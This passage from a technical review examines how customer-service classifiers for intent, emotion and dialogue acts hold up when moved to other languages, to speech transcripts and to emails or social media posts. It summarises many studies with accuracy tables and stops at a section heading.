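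In an earlier experiment, Majewska, Razumovskaia and colleagues (2022) found a gap of similar size on their test set and a larger one on their development set. For *Cross-Lingual Dialogue Dataset Creation via Outline-Based Generation*, they produced two Russian versions of the same English dialogues between a user and an assistant. Professional translators translated the dialogues for the first version. For the second, Russian speakers wrote the turns themselves, with local names and places, from only short instructions such as "Express the desire to search for one-way flights". Fifteen Russian speakers compared matching excerpts and judged the second version more natural 80% of the time.

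The researchers then trained mBERT on English data machine-translated into Russian. Intent accuracy on the test set was 34.6% for the professional translations and 31.8% for the dialogues written by Russian speakers. On the development set, the figures were 48.3% and 40.3%. These gaps probably overstate how much translated tests would raise an English-trained classifier's scores, because this classifier was trained on translated Russian, which gave it an advantage on translated tests. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, which found that models trained on translated data adapt to its quirks and score higher on tests with the same quirks.

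Poor translation can also make a test too hard. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on benchmark questions with translation errors. One wrong word probably matters more in an exam-style question than in "Where is my parcel?", so the effect on intent classification may be smaller.

For short, common requests, a human-checked translation of the English test seems likely to give a score within a few points of the score on a test originally written in the target language. It can still miss a large drop if customers in the new country ask for things that English-speaking customers never mention, because those requests aren't in the English test.

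### Training on English alone

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Multilingual Task Oriented Dialog* (2018), Schuster and colleagues at Facebook used a wide range of now-outdated methods to train classifiers on about 30,500 English requests about alarms, reminders and the weather. Intent accuracy was 99.1% in English. Among the versions trained on untranslated English text, the best reached 53.9% in Spanish and 70.7% in Thai.

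Their simplest version had no pretrained knowledge of either language and scored 36% in Spanish and 39% in Thai. Even with only three topics to choose from, it chose the right one just 38% to 39% of the time. The higher scores in Thai are surprising, but Schuster and colleagues suspect the difference is an artefact. They had no bilingual Thai speaker to settle disagreements between annotators, so they discarded the disputed Thai requests, which may have been the hard ones.

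Two multilingual encoders still had this problem, even though they had learned from text in many languages before being trained on intents. Majewska and colleagues trained XLM-R and mBERT on the English Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset and tested them on dialogues that native speakers had written from outlines. XLM-R scored 29.9% in Indonesian, 27.6% in Russian and 19.6% in Swahili, while mBERT scored 17.6%, 22.8% and 6.1%.

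Language only partly explains these low scores. The test included topics that were missing from the English training data, such as alarms and payments, and a change of topic can lower scores a lot on its own. *MULTI3NLU++* (2022) measured this by switching between banking and hotels while training and testing in the same language. With the largest training sets and a simple classifier, the better of two encoders had F1 scores of only 35 and 43 out of 100 in English for the two directions. The same encoder scored 32 and 39 in Amharic, so the language made much less difference than the topic. A classifier trained on English parcel chats will probably do worse on Spanish banking chats because of both changes.

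A test from February 2026 covers many more languages. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a classifier learned 20 kinds of request from 160 English examples, eight for each kind. It was then tried on 200 translated requests in each of 30 languages. Some of the results were:

| Language | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Czech | 54.0 |
| Romanian | 51.0 |
| Khmer | 48.0 |
| Hindi | 44.5 |
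| Danish | 42.0 |
| Nepali | 29.0 |
| Telugu | 16.5 |
| Swahili | 13.0 |
| Tamil | 12.5 |
| Burmese | 11.5 |

Eight examples per class is very little training data in any language, so the differences between languages are more informative than the scores themselves. Random guessing would score 5%. With 200 requests per language, each score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so Danish may not be worse than Khmer. But Danish is closely related to English and shows no visible advantage over Khmer or Georgian (49.0%). The difference between Khmer and Tamil is much too large to be chance.

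The amount and content of the English training data matter too. *INJONGO* (Yu, Alabi and colleagues, 2025) contains requests in 16 African languages, which native speakers wrote after seeing an English example. The requests cover 40 intents in areas such as banking and travel. For instance, a Xhosa speaker saw a request to send ten dollars from Bank of America to Capital One and wrote one about sending 200 rand between two South African banks.

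The researchers then trained on English requests and tested in the African languages. With 400 English examples, accuracy was 16.1% if the English came from African writers and 4.0% if it came from an existing dataset with mostly Western content. Both scores are too low to be useful, perhaps because 400 examples are too few for 40 intents. With 25 or more examples per intent, the source of the English made no significant difference, and the number of examples mattered more. Training on more English chats might therefore improve a company's classifier in other languages, even if its English score has stopped improving.

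A newer encoder alone may not improve accuracy much in widely spoken languages. *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports intent accuracy on MASSIVE averaged over 15 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Its three new encoders scored between 86.5% and 87.5%, against 86.3% for the smallest version of XLM-R, which is about five years older. These averages don't measure transfer from English separately and can hide a bad result in one language.

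None of these experiments trained a current model on thousands of English customer-service messages and then tested it on messages that customers wrote in another language. The logistics benchmark comes closest, but its models were trained on three languages. Its results suggest that a modern model trained on plenty of English might lose only a few points in a major language, but a company can't assume this.

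### Languages with little text, and messages in two languages

Models learn most about languages with a lot of text online. Both fine-tuned and prompted models have the most trouble with low-resource languages, which have little online text. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting in detail, using models from 2024 and earlier.

GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, received a list of the 40 intents and no examples. It was right 80.9% of the time in English and 84.5% in Swahili, but only 43.7% in Wolof and 15.1% in Ewe. Its average over the 16 African languages was 65.1% in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives 70.6%. Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, was about as accurate as GPT-4o in English (81.1%) but averaged only 38.5% in the African languages. As with mBERT, the English scores did not predict this difference.

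The best encoder, pretrained on text in all 16 languages, averaged 93.7%. But it was also fine-tuned on 2,240 labelled requests in each language, so this is the result a company could get after paying for local labels, not a measure of transfer from English. XLM-R, fine-tuned on the same labels, averaged 84.5%, scoring 96.7% in Swahili and 69.6% in Kinyarwanda. Labelled examples therefore didn't fully make up for limited pretraining in a language.

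Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these levels are out of date. Yu and colleagues connect the differences between languages to the amount of text available online, which is large for Swahili. That likely cause remains, so the order of the languages may have changed less. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) found that how well a language model translates strongly predicts its scores on other multilingual tests, with a median correlation of about 0.9 across 14 models. Poor translation into or out of Ewe would therefore be a good reason to distrust the intents a model assigns to Ewe messages. This check is not sufficient, though, because a model can translate a complaint well and still assign a different label from the one a particular company would use.

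Some customers also mix two languages in one message, which is called code-mixing. A customer in Texas might write, "Mi pedido says delivered pero no llegó nada" ("My order says delivered but nothing arrived"). A company that detects the language first and then picks a classifier for it would have to choose either the English or the Spanish one, even though the message contains both languages. A single multilingual classifier avoids this choice, but its training data may include few such sentences.

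*Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that language models often struggle with text that mixes languages, known as code-mixing. The weaknesses it lists concern grammar, factual accuracy and safety rather than intent labels, so it is uncertain how much accuracy a customer-service classifier would lose. Existing benchmarks underrepresent code-mixing, according to He and colleagues, who report no separate accuracy for it. A classifier that scores well in English and in Spanish may still score poorly on messages that mix the two. If many customers write this way, the company needs to test those messages separately.

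### Emotions and other labels

Emotion labels depend more on local norms than intent labels do, so they may transfer less well to other languages. Most of the available customer-service studies don't test this, even when they involve several languages.

Labat and colleagues trained a Dutch encoder to classify emotions in Dutch chats and an English encoder to do the same in corrected English translations of those chats. The results were nearly the same, with 74.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.43 in Dutch, and 73.9% and 0.44 in English. A classifier can therefore learn these labels about equally well from either version, but these results don't show how well an English-trained classifier would work on Dutch, or whether people in Britain would express the same annoyance in the same way.

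The same model, GPT-5 nano, was tested in both English and Dutch on a harder task, predicting a customer's next emotion before the customer wrote anything. Without training examples, it was right 16% of the time in one language and 21% in the other. (The paper's table gives the higher figure for English, but its text gives it for Dutch.) When the model only had to predict how positive or negative the customer would be, accuracy was about 36% in both languages. Both tasks are so hard for the model that the comparison is of little use for an ordinary emotion classifier.

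Results are less even on real support chats. In *Dialogue Quality and Emotion Annotations for Customer Support Conversations*, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) labelled 612 chats in which customers wrote in German or Portuguese and agents wrote in English, with machine translation between them. They fine-tuned XLM-R on eight labels, including anger, frustration and neutral. Macro-F1 was 0.48 and 0.45 in the two German collections and between 0.31 and 0.40 in the three Portuguese ones.

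Something other than language may explain this gap. The largest German collection has 370 chats, while the only one in European Portuguese has 21, with about four used for testing. The collections also come from different companies, and each language had a single annotator, so a stricter annotator could make a language seem harder to classify. The training data again included German and Portuguese, so the scores don't measure transfer from English.

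The scores for anger are more worrying for a company that wants to find upset customers. F1 for anger was 0.31 in the largest German collection and zero in all three Portuguese ones, where the classifier identified no angry messages correctly. Accuracy in those three collections was between 78% and 84%, because most messages are neutral. Only about 1% of messages in the whole dataset are angry, so a few mistakes can reduce the score for a small collection to zero. A company would need many more angry messages in each language to tell whether its classifier finds them.

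The same study did test English-only training for labels that describe the quality of a message. The researchers trained XLM-R on English conversations and applied it both to chats in the customers' languages and to English translations of those chats. They measured the average recall of the two classes, for which guessing gives 50%. Scores for whether a reply made sense were almost equal, at 58.3% in the customers' languages and 58.6% in English, but the English score was already close to guessing and had little room to fall. The score for whether a message was correctly written was 70.6% in English and 63.6% in the customers' languages. This label depends on grammar, so a lower score in other languages isn't surprising.

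A related experiment had stronger English results. In *Towards Multilingual Automatic Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2023) trained XLM-R on everyday English conversations to rate replies. Its ratings of whether a reply made sense in context had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.66 in English, 0.64 to 0.66 in Portuguese, German, French, Chinese and Spanish, and 0.59 in Japanese. For whether a reply was understandable on its own, the correlation was 0.38 in English and 0.20 in Japanese.

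One label transferred well to most languages, while another, from the same kind of model and training text, lost almost half of its correlation in Japanese. The test replies were corrected translations that kept the ratings people had given to the English originals. The test therefore doesn't measure whether Japanese readers would judge the replies differently, which could make emotion labels less accurate.

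*UWB at WASSA-2024 Shared Task 2* (2025) describes an emotion classification competition that supplied English training data for six labels, including anger and sadness, and tested entries in English, Dutch, Russian, Spanish and French. A company could test an English-trained emotion classifier on its own chats the same way, as long as speakers of each language label the messages themselves instead of copying labels from English translations. Classifiers that identify dialogue acts or predict which customers will leave would need separate tests, because none of these studies measured how well they transfer between languages.

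## How well does it work on phone calls and speech transcripts?

A classifier trained on typed text usually loses accuracy on phone calls because people speak differently from how they type, and the software that transcribes the calls gets some words wrong. In tests from 2021 to 2023, models trained on written dialogues did much worse on speech, although the written and spoken dialogues often differed in other ways too. Speech recognisers and language models have improved since then. None of these experiments trained a classifier on a company's real chats and tested it on real calls to the same company, so the loss in that case is unknown.

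### What a call looks like as text

A customer who would type "Where's my refund?" might say on the phone, "hi um I'm calling about my, my parcel, no sorry, the refund for the parcel". The transcript contains a filler ("um"), a repeated word and a self-correction, and the parcel comes up before the refund. Many speech recognisers add no punctuation, so a question has no question mark. Calls also contain many backchannels, the "mm-hmm" and "uh-huh" that show someone is listening.

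In *Topic Matching in the Wild*, Rahbar, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured some of these features in English customer-service calls at 11 companies. They split the calls into utterances, each a stretch of speech that the recogniser had finished processing. About 24% of utterances contained a filler or a phrase such as "you know", and 11% contained an immediately repeated word. The median utterance was ten words long, so a classifier may have to label part of a sentence.

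Whole turns are longer and less direct in real calls than in template-based dialogues. In the real calls that Gung and colleagues examined, turns that stated an intent averaged about 24 words, compared with 14 in the template-based Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. Six dialogue researchers rated how concise the customers were from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.9 for the real calls and 4.7 for the template-based dialogues. In one of the imitation calls, a customer reporting a lost bank card also mentions house supplies, store points and a meal out, so only a small part of the text the classifier receives reveals the intent.

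The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a customer says, "I do not want to cancel my contract", and the transcript reads, "I do want to cancel my contact", one of the eight words is missing and one is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%. The wrong word probably does no harm, but the missing "not" reverses the meaning. Two recognisers with the same error rate can therefore affect a classifier very differently.

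The recogniser that Rahbar and colleagues used has a word error rate of 14% in English. Recognisers can attach a confidence score to each word, and a company might send low-confidence calls to a person. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, point out that these scores can't flag a missing word, because the transcript has no word to score. They also separate errors caused by poor audio from those caused by accents or unfamiliar words. Asking the customer to repeat a product name may help if the audio was poor, but not if the recogniser doesn't know the name. The company may then need to adapt the recogniser.

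### Talking to a person and talking to a bot

People also change how they write depending on who they think will read it. *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents* (Hewitt and Beaver, 2020) compared about 16,800 live chats with human agents and 27,700 conversations with a virtual agent at the same financial company. Customers averaged 14 words per turn with human agents and 9 with the virtual agent, even counting the text of links they clicked. They thanked human agents about once every five turns and the virtual agent about once every twenty.

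The live chats dated from 2017 and the virtual-agent conversations from 2020, and the virtual agent may have handled easier problems. But the same change occurred within single sessions. When the virtual agent passed customers to a person, the customers' turns grew from an average of 8 words to 12.5, and their misspellings rose from 1.6% to 4.6% of words. Hewitt and Beaver, whose employer builds virtual agents, report that agents trained on a company's live chats sometimes had surprising gaps in understanding once customers used them.

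This difference persists with newer chatbots. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) at Amazon had a language model rate customer messages on six scales. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar than messages to chatbots based on language models. The ratings for clarity, useful detail and strength of emotion did not differ detectably. The grammar result can be consistent with the lower misspelling rate that Hewitt and Beaver found with their virtual agent, since a message such as "refund status order" is ungrammatical but correctly spelled.

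Zhang and Yu then trained a language model to identify intents from 13,000 opening messages to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding terse and formal rewrites of the training messages raised accuracy by 2.9% relative to the original model. Training on only one style of rewrite lowered accuracy. The combined set was also three times as large, so the gain could come partly from the extra data. Rewriting the incoming chatbot messages to resemble messages to people lowered accuracy by 1.9%. The published results are all relative changes on chatbot messages, so they can't be used to work out how much accuracy the model lost in going from messages to human agents to messages to chatbots.

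When a classifier trained on chats with human agents is used on an automated phone line, the customers are speaking instead of typing, and they are talking to a machine instead of a person.

### Testing on real calls

The clearest results on real customer-service calls come from the dialogue-act classifiers that Gung and colleagues tested in 2023. The table gives their scores out of 100, including precision and recall, and also covers a version trained on real calls from other domains.

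| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template-based written dialogues with a bot | 40.8 | 26.1 | 31.6 |
| Imitation support calls | 64.6 | 46.8 | 54.1 |
| Real calls from other domains | 63.3 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Real calls from the same domain | 67.1 | 61.9 | 64.2 |

The classifier trained on written dialogues missed about three-quarters of the dialogue acts. Training on the imitation calls gave about the same precision as training on real calls from other domains, but recall was ten points lower. People transcribed all the real calls by hand, so speech recognition errors can't explain these differences. Real callers probably ask for and give information in ways that the people imitating them didn't think of.

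The gap between 31.6 and 64.2 reflects more than the move from chat to phone, because the written dialogues also followed templates and had customers addressing a bot. A company's own chat logs contain real customers writing to human agents without templates, so a classifier trained on them would probably have a smaller gap, though the experiment doesn't measure how much smaller.

The last two rows better show how much changing domain lowers the score, which was by less than 5 points when both the training and test data were real calls. When Gung and colleagues trained and tested the same classifier design on imitation calls, F1 was about 86, or 84 on a domain left out of training. The version trained on imitation calls scored 54 on real calls. A company that tested its classifier on phone calls acted out by staff could therefore get a score more than 30 points too high.

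### Cleaning the transcript

Before a transcript reaches the classifier, software often removes fillers and punctuation and replaces colloquial forms with standard ones. This makes speech look more like written text, which might help a classifier trained on chat, but it can also delete the words that distinguish one dialogue act from another.

*ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam, October 2026) tested six dialogue act classifiers on three collections of English transcripts, from telephone conversations, meetings and scripted call-centre calls. The classifiers ranged from a simple word-count model to RoBERTa, an English encoder from 2019. The study compared nine versions of the transcripts: the original, seven with different features removed or standardised, and one with random errors.

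The table shows RoBERTa's macro-F1, averaged over five training runs. "Heavily cleaned" means lower-case text without punctuation, fillers, backchannels or colloquial forms.

| Collection | Original | Fillers and backchannels removed | Heavily cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone conversations | 0.449 | 0.447 | 0.393 |
| Meetings | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.485 |
| Call-centre calls | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.698 |

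Heavy cleaning lowered the average score of all five neural classifiers in all three collections. The researchers cleaned the training and test transcripts the same way, so these losses come from deleted information, not from a mismatch between training and test data. A classifier trained on punctuated chats and used on unpunctuated transcripts would be affected by both the missing information and the mismatch.

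The loss on call-centre calls came from deleting "fillers". The software's list of fillers included "uh-huh", "mhm" and similar words, which define "backchannel", one of the 16 dialogue-act labels. Deleting them left 38 of the 50 backchannels in the collection with no text.

The test set contained only 16 backchannels, and the word-count classifier found 12 of them both before and after the deletion. But the number of utterances it labelled as backchannels rose from 34 to about 130, presumably because it had learned to give this label to empty text and the deletion had emptied other utterances too. Its F1 for backchannels therefore fell from 0.48 to 0.16, which accounts for 0.02 of its total loss of 0.05 in macro-F1.

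When Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam deleted only "um", "uh" and "erm", no backchannel became empty, and the drop in score on call-centre calls shrank to almost zero for the four neural classifiers with reliable baselines. In meetings, deleting these words still lowered all six classifiers' scores by 0.015 to 0.039. People in meetings say "um" to keep others from interrupting, and the meeting labels include a class for holding the floor in this way.

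Removing punctuation also lowered the word-count classifier's macro-F1, by 0.036 on telephone conversations and 0.078 on meetings. The first test showed practically no effect because the classifier's standard settings discard punctuation before training. The call-centre transcripts had no punctuation to remove.

Intent classifiers probably depend less on these features, since "uh-huh" rarely indicates what a customer wants. A company that classifies dialogue acts should keep the uncleaned transcript, or at least check that its cleaning rules don't delete words that define a label.

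### What recognition errors do

The Dialog System Technology Challenges are public competitions for dialogue software, and two of them used speech to test models trained on written dialogues. For the tenth, Kim, Liu and colleagues (*How Robust r u?*, 2021) recorded 107 conversations between people playing tourists and agents in San Francisco. One task was to detect questions that needed an answer from a list of frequently asked questions, such as what a hotel charges for parking. Two existing models had F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on mostly written dialogues, but 0.77 and 0.76 on speech-recogniser output.

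Almost all of the loss was in recall. The models missed more than a third of the questions but rarely raised a false alarm. One transcript had "how much parking coast", and another had "expensive pressure engine" in place of "expensive price range". If a classifier for upset customers failed in the same way, the company would see fewer flags and might conclude that callers were happier than chat customers.

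Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with transcripts typed by people, to separate the effect of recognition errors from that of differences between speech and writing. Recognition errors had a large effect on detecting questions. On a second task, extracting details such as a hotel's area and price range, F1 was 0.91 on written dialogues, 0.49 on human transcripts of speech and 0.43 on recogniser output, so recognition errors did not cause most of the drop. Some of the drop was unrelated to speech, because the model had trained on conversations about Cambridge in England and had not seen the names of San Francisco hotels.

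The recogniser in these tests had a word error rate of 24%, compared with the 14% that Rahbar and colleagues report for call-centre speech in 2026, so recognition errors probably harm classification less now.

The next competition did not change the city. In *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022) made three spoken versions of the customer's turns from one set of typed dialogues. A synthetic voice read the turns aloud, people read them aloud, and other people said them in their own words. The table shows how often their largest model got every detail of the customer's request right. The right-hand column shows results for the same model after training on a speech recogniser's transcripts of synthetic voices reading the typed training dialogues.

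| Tested on | Trained on typed text (%) | Trained on recognised speech (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typed text | 52.8 | 43.0 |
| Synthetic voice | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| People reading aloud | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| People using their own words | 26.1 | 30.9 |

The accuracy of the model trained on typed text fell by half when people read the same words aloud, and by less than 2 more points when they chose their own words. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that the speech recogniser caused only a small part of the loss in extracting details. But the speakers in the 2022 test worked from a written script, and Soltau and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings contain fewer self-corrections than natural conversation. The test therefore provides little evidence of how real callers phrase things.

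An intent classifier would also lose less accuracy than these percentages suggest, because the model tested here had to copy names and times exactly. When the speech recogniser wrote "marcy" for the town of Moxee, it caused an error that would not affect the intent "book a train".

A company with no recorded calls might test the classifier on transcripts of a synthetic voice reading out its chats, but the table suggests that the score would be too high. The recogniser got 8% of words wrong with the synthetic voice and 12% with people, and the typed-text model was 4 to 6 points more accurate on the synthetic voice.

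### Training on recognised speech

A classifier that will receive a speech recogniser's output can also be trained on that output, so that it can learn that "parking coast" means "parking cost". In the 2022 test, this raised accuracy on people's own words from 26.1% to 30.9%, recovering less than a fifth of the accuracy lost compared with typed text.

Replacing the recogniser worked equally well. With Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the word error rate for people reading aloud fell from 12% to under 9%. The model trained on typed text then reached 30.9% on people's own words without retraining. Doing both raised it to 34.3%. For a company that already has a working chat classifier, a better recogniser may be the cheaper option because it requires no labelling or retraining.

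An earlier version of the same test made retraining look far more effective. Accuracy was 58.1% on typed text and 47.2% on recognised speech, and retraining raised the speech figure to 56.0%. Soltau and colleagues noticed that many of the same names and times appeared in the training and test dialogues. When they asked a model for a train to New York, it answered Cambridge, which it had memorised. After they replaced the names and times with new ones, a model of the same type scored 41.7% on typed text and 24.1% on people's own words, and retraining raised the second figure only to 25.6%. A company could be misled in the same way if its test calls are about the same few products as its training data.

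Another approach is to imitate speech in the training text. *TOD-DA* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that won the tenth competition with written dialogues altered to look like transcripts. The team added fillers, repetitions, false starts and corrections such as "cheaply, nope, moderately priced". They also swapped similar-sounding letters, and turned some of the text into synthetic speech and back into text with a speech recogniser. Their best system detected questions with an F1 of 0.92 on the competition's spoken test, while the two models trained on ordinary written dialogues scored 0.77 and 0.80.

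The simulated speech accounts for only part of this gain. Tian and colleagues also put San Francisco names into the training dialogues, and their best system combined several models. A single model from the same team scored 0.91, so combining models explains little of the improvement, but these results don't separate the effect of the names from that of the simulated speech.

Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam ran two tests on transcripts produced by a small version of the Whisper speech recogniser. For call-centre calls, they trained and tested their classifiers on Whisper transcripts with a word error rate of about 18%. Five of the six classifiers scored lower than with human transcripts, while GPT-2 scored slightly higher (0.677 against 0.667). For meetings, they trained on human transcripts and tested on Whisper transcripts with a word error rate of 41%. Macro-F1 fell by 0.14 to 0.28 across the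 six classifiers.

The two tests aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that matched training caused the better results on calls. The error rate was more than twice as high in the meetings, and scripted calls differ from meetings with several speakers. To isolate the effect of matching, the researchers would have to train one version on human transcripts of the meetings and another on Whisper transcripts, then test both on the same Whisper transcripts.

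Matching also can't restore words that the recogniser has lost. In their main experiment, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam randomly deleted 8% of words, replaced another 8% and inserted 4%, in both the training and test transcripts. This lowered macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of classifier and collection, by 0.03 to 0.23. Real recognition errors are less random, so they may be easier for a classifier to learn.

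### Dialects, and classifying the audio directly

Speech recognisers make more errors on speech that differs from their training data. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, tested how this affects intent classification in German. They trained models on about 2,500 standard German voice-assistant commands covering ten intents, and tested the models on standard German and on Bavarian, a dialect that people seldom write.

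The researchers compared a text classifier given the written commands, the same classifier given transcripts from a speech recogniser, and a speech model that classified the audio without producing a transcript. The table gives percent accuracy on their new recordings and the matching text. The first three rows are averages over four text encoders.

| Input | Standard German | Bavarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
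| Written commands | 81.8 | 58.8 |
| Transcripts from the smallest Whisper | 69.5 | 41.9 |
| Transcripts from the largest Whisper | 80.8 | 61.4 |
| Audio, using the largest Whisper's encoder | 82.7 | 72.5 |

In standard German, a classifier trained only on written text scored only 1 point lower on transcripts from the largest Whisper model than on written commands. The word error rate was 8%. With the smallest Whisper model, the word error rate was 43% and the score fell by 12 points. Recognition errors may now be a minor problem for short, clearly spoken requests in a language that the recogniser handles well.

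The results for Bavarian show that word error rate alone is a poor guide to how well a classifier will work on transcripts. Even the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 67% against the standard German version of the commands, yet the classifier did slightly better on its transcripts than on written Bavarian. Whisper tends to turn dialect into something like standard German, which the classifier was trained on. Blaschke and colleagues checked a sample of transcripts by hand and found that the words related to the intent were often preserved even when the rest of the sentence was wrong. Most of the gap between written Bavarian and written German remained, though, and weaker recognisers gave worse results.

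For standard German, classifying the audio directly was no better on average than classifying a transcript, but for Bavarian it was 11 points better with the largest Whisper model. The speech model doesn't need to convert the sounds into standard German spelling, so wrongly transcribed words can't affect its classification. A company would need labelled recordings to train such a model and couldn't reuse its chat classifier.

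The test used short commands, and one person read all the recordings in the table. Real callers hesitate, interrupt and explain, and telephone audio is often worse. When Blaschke and colleagues trained some text classifiers on recognised speech, some improved and others got worse, which is another reason not to assume that matched training will help. For an English-speaking company, the most useful lesson is to report accuracy separately for callers with different accents, because average accuracy could be good even if the recogniser transcribes one group's calls badly.

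### Language models on real calls

A company can also prompt a language model with a description of each label instead of training a classifier on chats. Rahbar and colleagues tested this on their real call transcripts. Given an utterance and a topic, such as requesting a refund, a model answered yes or no to whether the customer was talking about that topic. Three people had labelled each of the 2,655 utterance-topic pairs.

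Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.85 when given a short description of the topic, compared with 0.72 for a search for key phrases. The two had similar precision, but the language model found 83% of the matches and the phrase search found 63%, mainly because callers often didn't use the expected phrases. Six small encoders scored at most 0.71 by comparing the vectors of the utterance and the topic. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned these encoders, so the result doesn't show that a trained classifier would do as badly.

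How the topic was described also mattered, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 when it received the list of key phrases instead of a description. Speed also matters during a live call. Gemini 3 Flash typically took 1.7 seconds per decision, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took about a third of a second and scored 0.83, almost as well as Gemini 3 Flash did with a description.

These scores show that a current language model can work on noisy transcripts without any labelled calls. Rahbar and colleagues had no human transcripts for comparison, so it is unclear how much the noise lowered the scores. They also excluded 73 pairs that most annotators marked "ambiguous" or on which no majority agreed. A live system would have to decide on such utterances too, so its accuracy would be somewhat lower.

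### From calls to chat

Some companies instead have years of labelled calls and need a classifier for a new chat service. The closest evidence is a 2022 test by Soltau and colleagues, in which training on recognised speech instead of typed text lowered the largest model's accuracy on typed text by 7 to 10 points. Accuracy fell from 52.8% to 43.0% with one speech recogniser, and from 52.7% to 45.3% with another, Whisper.

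Even so, the model trained on recognised speech was more accurate on typed text than on any kind of speech. Typed text contains no recognition errors, which may make up for some of the mismatch with the training data. A classifier trained on calls could score higher on chats than on calls and still be worse on chats than one trained on them, so the company should compare it with one trained on some labelled chats before deciding it is good enough.

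The loss could well be larger with real calls. The training speech in this test was synthetic voices reading typed sentences, so its wording matched the typed dialogues. A classifier trained on real calls would have learned from long spoken explanations and then have to label short chat messages such as "refund??". It might also have learned to rely on fillers and backchannels, which are rare in chat.

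## How well does it work on emails, social media posts and other written text?

A classifier trained on conversations can label some written text almost as well as one trained on that text, but it can do much worse, especially on emails. The few direct tests date from 2009 to 2019, and none used customer-service messages. In a 2018 study of phone-company customers, classifiers trained on tweets did only slightly worse on chatbot messages, but this tested the opposite direction, from written text to conversation.

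### One complaint in three forms

Suppose a customer types in a live chat, "hi, my lamp arrived broken". The agent asks whether she wants a refund or a replacement, and she answers, "refund pls". She then adds, "can you also change my delivery address?" A classifier that labels each turn gets one request at a time, and the agent's question makes the short answer clear.

By email, the same customer might write:

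> Subject: Re: Re: Your order
>
> Hello, the replacement lamp has arrived broken too. I would like my money back this time, and please change my delivery address to the one below. If you can't sort this out by Friday, I will close my account.
>
> Kind regards, Maria Lopez, Accounts Manager, 12 Mill Lane
>
> On 3 March, Customer Care wrote: Your new lamp is on its way. Click here to track your parcel.

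A classifier that outputs one label per message can label this email for only one of the refund, the new address and the threat to leave, and its label might match none of them. The words "track your parcel" come from the company's earlier email, but unless software removes the quoted text, they may lead the classifier to label the customer's email as parcel tracking. "Accounts Manager" in the signature could also lead to a wrong label.

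On social media, a customer might post, "Third broken lamp in a row from @LampShop, brilliant work. Off to @BrightHome then." The post contains no request, and the praise is sarcastic. The customer is leaving LampShop, but a classifier can detect this only if it works out that BrightHome is a competitor.

Emails and social media posts don't usually follow an agent's message the way a chat turn does. If the classifier also takes the agent's last turn as input, that part will be empty. This may matter little for emails, because customers usually explain the background themselves. But training on turns like "refund pls" gives a classifier few examples of requests that come after three sentences of explanation.

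Whole chats often contain several requests too. In *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026), a language model extracted almost 148,200 separate concerns from 90,048 support chats, or about 1.6 per chat. The concerns in a chat are often in different turns, though. Allowing several labels per email would help, but some current systems allow only one. For example, the prompt in *RAILS* (2026), which uses a language model to sort support tickets, requires exactly one label per ticket.

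A company could also classify each sentence of an email separately, but some sentences, such as "Please do the same for my other order," would be unclear on their own. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) addresses this by giving the model the full review as context for each sentence, and it allows several emotions per sentence. A classifier trained on single chat turns would need retraining to use the added context properly.

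### What real customer emails contain

Affolter (2018), in *Intelligent Customer Pathway*, studied about 23,000 emails that opened customer-service cases at the publisher Elsevier. The raw text included HTML tags, headers and footers, and its structure depended on the customer's email program and whether the email had been forwarded.

The median email was 112 or 122 words long (the thesis gives both figures), while the live chats that Hewitt and Beaver studied averaged 14 words per turn. Most of these emails would fit within the 512-token limit of an older encoder after the HTML was removed. But the mean was 197 words, so some emails were much longer, and the encoder might cut off their ends. Shorter emails could also exceed the limit if the HTML were left in.

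Some of the labels also couldn't be inferred from the emails. Elsevier's staff recorded one of eight contact reasons for each case after resolving it, sometimes after more emails had made the problem clear. When two agents tried to label 500 first emails from the text alone, they found 36 that were spam or contained no information about the problem. For three of the eight reasons, 10% to 15% of the emails had no apparent connection with the recorded reason. A classifier would probably be marked wrong on most of those emails, even if it interpreted the text correctly. A company that uses old case records to test its chat classifier on email should have people check a sample of the labels first.

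### From tweets to chatbot messages

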